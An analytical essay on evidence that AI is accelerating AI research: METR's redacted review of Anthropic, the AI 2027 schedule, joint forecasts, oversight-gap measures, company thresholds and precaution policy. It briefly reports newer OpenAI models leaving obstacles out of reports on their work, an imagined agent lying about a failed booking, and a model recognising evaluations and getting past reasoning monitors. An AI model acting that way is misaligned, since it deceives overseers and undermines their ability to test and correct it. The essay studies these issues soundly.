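In its June article, Anthropic describes a test it repeats with each new model, in which the model has to make the code that trains a small AI system run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results don't measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, because they depend heavily on how wasteful the original code was, and Anthropic's engineers have already removed most of the easy waste from the code that trains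 Claude. Anthropic itself warns against reading the results as a real-world speed-up in training.

### The withheld evidence and the extra computing power

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that it could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress are especially important because they would show whether Anthropic was getting more ability out of the same computing power, which a software feedback loop requires.

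Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He has a point, since anyone worried about acceleration should not want to publish instructions for it. But the same argument would justify withholding the evidence from the public no matter how fast the company was moving.

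METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and it lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe. Some readers have inferred that the redacted evidence must make a stronger case than the published evidence. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying this. METR may be, but it also writes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

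It therefore matters how far METR's judgement can be trusted. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion about it. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. However, its findings are more convincing because the team had apparently not expected to find much acceleration. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

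Sceptics have also objected that Anthropic was buying more computing power over the same period. Benjamin Todd raised a version of this objection before METR's study. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he suggested that Mythos Preview's results might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute (the computing power used to train a model), and that the company might not be able to sustain the increase.

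According to Bot Mutiny, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have grown. If it tripled every year, both before and after October 2025, it would account for a large part of the progress in both periods, but not for the difference between them. Total spending is a poor guide to growth in training compute, because a company whose sales are growing also buys computers to serve its customers.

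That statement answers Todd's worry well but the wider one only partly, because it is about training compute. The researchers Forethought interviewed were more concerned about compute for experiments. If Anthropic could run many more experiments in 2026 because it had more computers, its models might have improved faster without AI doing any more of the research. METR examined experiment compute as a possible future bottleneck, but in its published conclusion it rules out only training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

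### Why a doubled pace is not yet a loop

If more training compute did not double the pace, AI might have, but so might several other things. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. A good new method was thus enough to almost double the field's pace at a time when AI agents could do very little research.

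Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that one researcher at Anthropic told METR it was probably the biggest factor, and that the company's staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stresses how uncertain this is. The months before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

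Anthropic's staff would probably put AI's contribution much higher. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the best internal model in October, roughly double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, 12 times the productivity would make research almost four times as fast. That is well above METR's estimate of the acceleration, even if AI caused all of it.

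The research speed-up is smaller than the headline figure. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without the additional help from AI would have been 1.2. That help therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). Kwa's estimate for the spring also leads to about 1.7, by a different method. Both methods are rough, so the agreement may be luck, but both suggest a speed-up well above 1 and well below what the staff report.

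AI can speed up research in this way without working alone. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. METR also heard of "signs of life" in autonomous work, and thinks such work may matter more soon. For now, though, Anthropic is somewhere between assistance and delegation, where all three claims of the normal-technology view still hold.

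Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, the loop might not sustain itself. Comparing the pace of progress in two periods can show that it rose, but not whether it is still rising. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points on an index in one year and 20 in the next because better tools made its researchers twice as effective. If the tools then stop improving, the models will gain another 20 points in the third year, but if each improvement to the tools leads to another, the models may gain 40.

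An accelerating loop also has to speed up without added outside resources, but Anthropic has been adding both people and computers. Its doubled pace reflects those additions as well as AI's help. How much of that pace would remain if the additions stopped depends on the returns to research, which the published part of METR's study does not measure.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) takes the more alarming possibility seriously. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That conclusion depends mostly on the compounding, and a steady doubling would not compound. But METR's findings give her some support. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. Narayanan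 and Kapoor's second reason for doubt is that they expect such bottlenecks to appear. Bottlenecks could still emerge, and METR has little confidence in this part of its assessment, because its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information. The evidence for this part is also among the material that Anthropic withheld.

### Against the schedule of *AI 2027*

The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues is specific enough to compare with these figures, but its speed-ups of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 that March apply only to algorithmic progress. METR's estimate covers all improvement in the models, half of which the scenario attributes to more computing power. If AI multiplies algorithmic progress by *m* and leaves the growth of computing power alone, overall progress becomes

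(1 + *m*) / 2

times as fast. An algorithmic speed-up of 3 therefore doubles the overall pace.

Zvi concludes from METR's report that reality is several months ahead of the scenario. That is roughly right if AI caused all of the acceleration, because the doubling METR found in October 2026 would then match the scenario's figure for January 2027. The comparison changes if AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses.

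| METR's figure for the pace | Speed-up due to AI | Equivalent algorithmic speed-up | When the scenario reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | Between early 2026 and January 2027 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | Between January and March 2027 |

By METR's central estimate, Anthropic was close to the scenario's schedule, but METR would not have been surprised if the company were anywhere from more than half a year behind to a few months ahead. The comparison also slightly understates the speed-up because it assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025.

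The forecasters' own comparison is a little less favourable to the scenario, putting events at roughly 70 to 90% of its pace. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, October 2026 in reality would correspond to a point between late April and mid-August 2026 in the story. The algorithmic speed-up in that part of the story is between 1.5 and 3, so the forecasters' judgement is consistent with METR's central estimate.

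A good match with the scenario at this stage is little evidence of who is right, because the scenario and the normal-technology view both allow for people working considerably faster with AI in 2026. Their predictions diverge in 2027. In the scenario, the overall pace rises from twice the normal rate in January to more than five times in June. If better tools have only doubled Anthropic's pace once, it will still be about twice the normal rate in June.

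## How anyone would know that the condition has been met

Policymakers can use Narayanan and Kapoor's concession only if someone can tell when its condition has been met. Strong AGI in everyday use would be unmistakable, but by then it would be too late to act on the warning. Policymakers need earlier signs, and an obvious place to start looking is the set of forecasts that both camps signed in November 2025.

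### The joint forecasts a year later

The six signatories of the Asterisk statement described the world they expected before strong AGI. Some of their expectations have dates, and the others apply until strong AGI arrives.

| Expectation | Holds until | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot work autonomously for long periods | Strong AGI | Wrong on a plain reading |
| AI research speeds up, but not dramatically | Strong AGI | Depends on what "dramatically" means |
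| One AI system may beat experts on all the main 2025 benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI cannot independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Wrong for mathematics, open for experimental science |
| People still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Holding |
| AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Cannot fail as worded |

The forecast about autonomy has been the least accurate. Agents worked for days on the shadow evaluations, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in an 88-hour run. The signatories wrote about what AI would be capable of, and it is plainly capable of working alone for a long time, if not reliably. They could answer that running for days means little if an agent usually fails, and on ordinary research work agents still fail more often than not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed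 35% of the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

The signatories said only that saturation of the benchmarks was possible, so their forecast could hardly have been wrong. Saturation is still incomplete. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the best models got about a third of the questions wrong on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. Even a perfect score would not settle the dispute between the two camps, because they disagree about what it would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, which means that a high score does not show the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The *AI 2027* forecasters consider some of them, including RE-Bench, important evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

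The signatories wrote only that they would not be much surprised if AI systems failed at errands in 2029. In a footnote they imagined a system that gets lost on an airline's website, fails to book the flight and then lies about it. A milder form of the last fault persists. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models are more likely than earlier ones to leave the obstacles they met out of their reports on their work.

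The forecast about science could be proved wrong before 2029 but can't be confirmed until then. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi's *AI #196* adds that other proofs keep coming and that Google has joined in. A defender of the forecast could say that mathematics is not science, or that Alpoge's part in the proof means Claude did not work independently. Neither defence is very convincing. People chose the problems, but most scientists also work on problems that somebody else posed. In 2025 the signatories would probably have agreed that such a proof within a year would count against them.

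If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about real-world feedback, AI should succeed first in mathematics, which needs none. Experimental science is different because a computer cannot check a claim about the world the way it checks a proof.

### Whether the view fails with the forecast

Because all six signed the joint statement, the failures count against both camps, but they count less against the three *AI 2027* forecasters, who had left more room for surprises. They agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029, and still thought it plausible in 2027. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the normal-technology view, and the year's results were twice as likely if the *AI 2027* forecasters were right as they were if the normal-technology view was right. That person's confidence should fall to 67%, or to 44% if the results were five times as likely. The joint statement gives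 no probabilities for these results, so readers have to guess which figure is closer.

The signatories' reasons matter more than the accuracy of their forecasts. They expected AI to spread gradually because industries hand over a task only once they trust AI to do it reliably and have built the interfaces and routines it needs. That reasoning does not depend on how long an agent can work alone, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not make a hospital purchase AI any faster. The forecasts about autonomy and science described the period before strong AGI badly, but the economic argument did not rely on them.

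Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI partly because it remains a tool without much advantage over the people who use it. An agent that works unsupervised for days is harder to describe as a tool, and in mathematics such agents now have an advantage over their users.

Six people who study AI for a living failed to foresee what it would be able to do a year later, which most directly weakens the claim that the medium term is foreseeable. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that planners need to foresee AI's effects, not its abilities, and their record on effects is good. That answer works for employment but less well for computer security, where an attacker can use a new ability on the day it becomes available.

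The description of the world before strong AGI also can't be revised indefinitely. If people decide that each new ability is compatible with normal technology only after it appears, the view stops making predictions about AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could avoid this by listing now which abilities they expect AI to lack in, say, 2028, and stating what they would conclude if it had them.

### Measuring the research itself

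Measuring AI research as it happens could give more warning than forecasts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Some track how much of the research AI does and how fast models improve. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors in code that AI writes.

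| Measure | What it could reveal | Effort for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from staff to computers | Low |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still decide what matters most | Low |
| Lists of AI's permissions | What AI may do inside the company | Low |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people do research or mostly check it | Moderate |
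| Incidents of AI subversion | How often AI works against its overseers | Moderate |
| Retrospectives on oversight | How many of AI's errors got past review | High |

No single measure is enough, and some are alarming only in combination. If a company relied on AI for more of its important decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI's work, the oversight gap would probably be growing. The gap could also shrink, because agents leave extensive records and a company can subject them to continuous monitoring that its employees would never accept.

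The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how hard a result can be for people to follow. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. At ten seconds a line, a person working full time would need about 24 years to read it. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks. Nobody had to read either version to know that the proof was correct, because a computer had checked it. A new training method has no such checker, so if AI produced one that was as hard to follow, people would have to either trust it without understanding it or not use it.

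OpenAI already publishes some of these measures. At customer prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year. The top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from half a day.

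These figures measure what goes into research. OpenAI got a better clue to the research speed-up by asking 101 research employees what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies that a team that loses 40% of its members works at about 76% of its old pace, so agents that make up for that loss make research about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about computing power implies a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Employees may have been comparing the newest agents with older ones instead of none, in which case the full effect is larger.

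On OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and the two figures come from different versions of the index and different periods. METR, by contrast, found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so a government that looked only at OpenAI would see much less cause for alarm than one that looked only at Anthropic.

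RAND and OpenAI both ask who comes up with research ideas, which bears more directly on whether research still needs people. iXBT reports that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who work on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

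OpenAI has also proposed a simpler measure of pace, the perplexity of models in the first stage of training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between when it predicts text, so lower is better. Zvi reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity avoids some of the trouble with indexes, which depend on how their designers space the tasks. But it covers only the first stage of training and doesn't show whether people or AI made the improvement.

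Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for an early warning system builds on the public leaderboard where they compare AI agents, and they intend to keep testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research. This would measure the bottleneck they consider most important, but only in models that outsiders can use. They could not use Anthropic's strongest public model for the shadow evaluations, and companies' unreleased models are even harder for them to access. The warning would therefore come late if the improvement happened in secret, which is the case both camps fear.

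### What the companies' thresholds require

Companies can test models that outsiders cannot, and two of them have set thresholds for automated research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company reaches its threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for at most five times what those employees cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

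Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration has three parts. First, the company must observe *or expect* progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computers, accounts for much of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

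To double the overall rate of progress, algorithmic progress would have to more than double if computing power kept growing at the same rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' progress in one. *AI 2027* places that algorithmic speed-up in January 2027.

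Anthropic's assessment changed quickly in the weeks before it sold shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, compares three versions of one paragraph in the company's prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

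The day before that last filing, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. That judgment is compatible with the filing, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a particular model. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination. Anthropic also does not identify the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expects from them.

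The August figures show how close the judgement can be. Anthropic had reported that its leading indicators indicated an acceleration factor below 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had passed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

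The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models on their capability for self-improvement. A model rates High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next rating, Critical, requires a model that outperforms every human researcher, or AI progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that rates High, and that the smaller Sol does not. OpenAI's wording doesn't rule out that an unreleased model reached High earlier.

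| Threshold | What would meet it | Met by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High rating | A very useful research assistant | Yes |
| Anthropic's doubled pace | Twice the progress, probably because of AI, and likely to accelerate further | Yes, by expectation |
| Anthropic's replacement test | AI that can do all its researchers' work | No |
| OpenAI's Critical rating | A superhuman AI researcher, or five times the 2024 pace | No |
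| Narayanan and Kapoor's condition for failure | Strong AGI in use within a decade | No |

The signatories of the joint statement expected that AI research would not accelerate dramatically before strong AGI. By Anthropic's definition of "dramatically", they were wrong or soon will be. But *AI 2027* includes a doubling of the overall pace well before its AI systems can do everything people can, so at least the three of the six signatories who co-wrote it must have meant something more dramatic. By their definition, the normal-technology view could still hold even though the companies have met both thresholds.

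Future tests may also be harder to trust. In Zvi's account, Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that behaves differently in tests could be more capable than its rating indicates.

### Who can see the indicators

Outsiders know about this only because two companies chose to or had to disclose it. Sarma and colleagues found in October 2026 that no leading AI company or chipmaker systematically reports how much of its research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. OpenAI's report later that autumn gave partial information on the last of these for one company. Anthropic disclosed its most important judgement in a filing meant to warn investors, which a company not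 selling shares would have had no reason to make.

Independent reviewers see more than the public does, under conditions that the company sets. For its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR received an unpublished supplement with results from the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. He thinks this is a good reason to have embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's.

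There is little disagreement about disclosure. The six signatories want companies to publish their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers who test AI systems. They also want the public to learn quickly about the latest capabilities and safety incidents, and think this would be worth doing even if self-improvement never happens. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and report signs of self-improvement. Ball, who opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, argues on Hyperdimensional for embedded evaluators, audits and disclosure of incidents in which companies lose control of an AI system.

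They have not yet agreed on who should receive the information. The joint statement would make most of it public, whereas Anthropic withheld details from METR's report to keep them from competitors. To avoid this conflict, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But a total would hide the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the first sign of an accelerating loop would probably appear at a single company.

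### Acting before the answer is known

Precaution has a simple argument in its favour when evidence arrives late. If *p* is the probability that research has begun to accelerate without limit, *D* the harm that early action would prevent and *c* the cost of acting, then acting early is worthwhile when

*p* · *D* > *c*.

If the probability *p* is 10%, the harm prevented has to be more than ten times the cost. People who think that runaway AI could kill everyone will consider the harm large enough even if *p* is much smaller.

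So far, the evidence has come late. Anthropic admits that it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and METR's judgement that the company might have crossed its threshold by 15 July became public only in November. A delay of almost four months would be far more damaging if the pace kept doubling than if it had doubled once.

Amodei has come to favour precaution, at least in part. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that he called in September for slower improvement in AI's capabilities. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). No safety incident prompted the decision. The company is moving more than a hundred employees to work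 such as safety and monitoring. Smaller experiments are continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

Amodei also wants federal law to bind every company. Developers would have to assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Regulators could block the release of a model they found too dangerous. The assessments before training and internal use bear most on self-improvement, because a company can run a self-improving system for months without releasing anything, and rules that begin at release would not cover that period.

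Voluntary restraint is a weak basis for any of this. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors continued. When Anthropic met its own threshold nine months later, its policy called for better security, comprehensive records of AI development and more testing, but not a pause. A long delay would also be expensive, because the company faces $70.7 billion in computing and infrastructure bills in the year to September 2027, according to Observer. Critics can add that a law slowing everyone down would suit a company that has already decided to slow down.

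Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience first. They deny that anyone can put a defensible number on *p*, so a government whose experts disagree about it by a factor of a hundred can't use the inequality to decide. They also think *c* is larger than it looks, because, as they argue in their April 2025 essay, keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure and leaves everyone else with less practice at defending themselves. Better defences are useful whether or not AI improves itself, and in the joint statement they and the *AI 2027* forecasters agree that using AI widely can help to build them. In the essay they also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal, which is a good argument for collecting the measures that Chan and colleagues propose.

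This argument is strong against drastic measures that would be hard to reverse. It is weaker against a delay of a few weeks or a requirement to assess a model before internal use, since neither concentrates power much or stops anyone from building defences. Resilience also takes time. If hospitals and small agencies need three years to build it and the warning comes a year late, a resilience-first policy has to begin well before anyone knows whether self-improvement is under way.

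The two approaches conflict less if governments decide in advance what would make them change course. They could require reporting and embedded evaluators now, and write into law stricter measures that would take effect if particular indicators crossed a threshold. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that policymakers prepare to change course, but they have not specified a threshold. It would be reasonable to require both that agents produce open-ended research that experts accept and that a company's pace of progress keep rising while its staff and computing power stay the same. Outside researchers can test for the first with public models. Only the companies have the data for the second, and none of them has held its staff and computing power constant for long enough to show whether its pace would keep rising.
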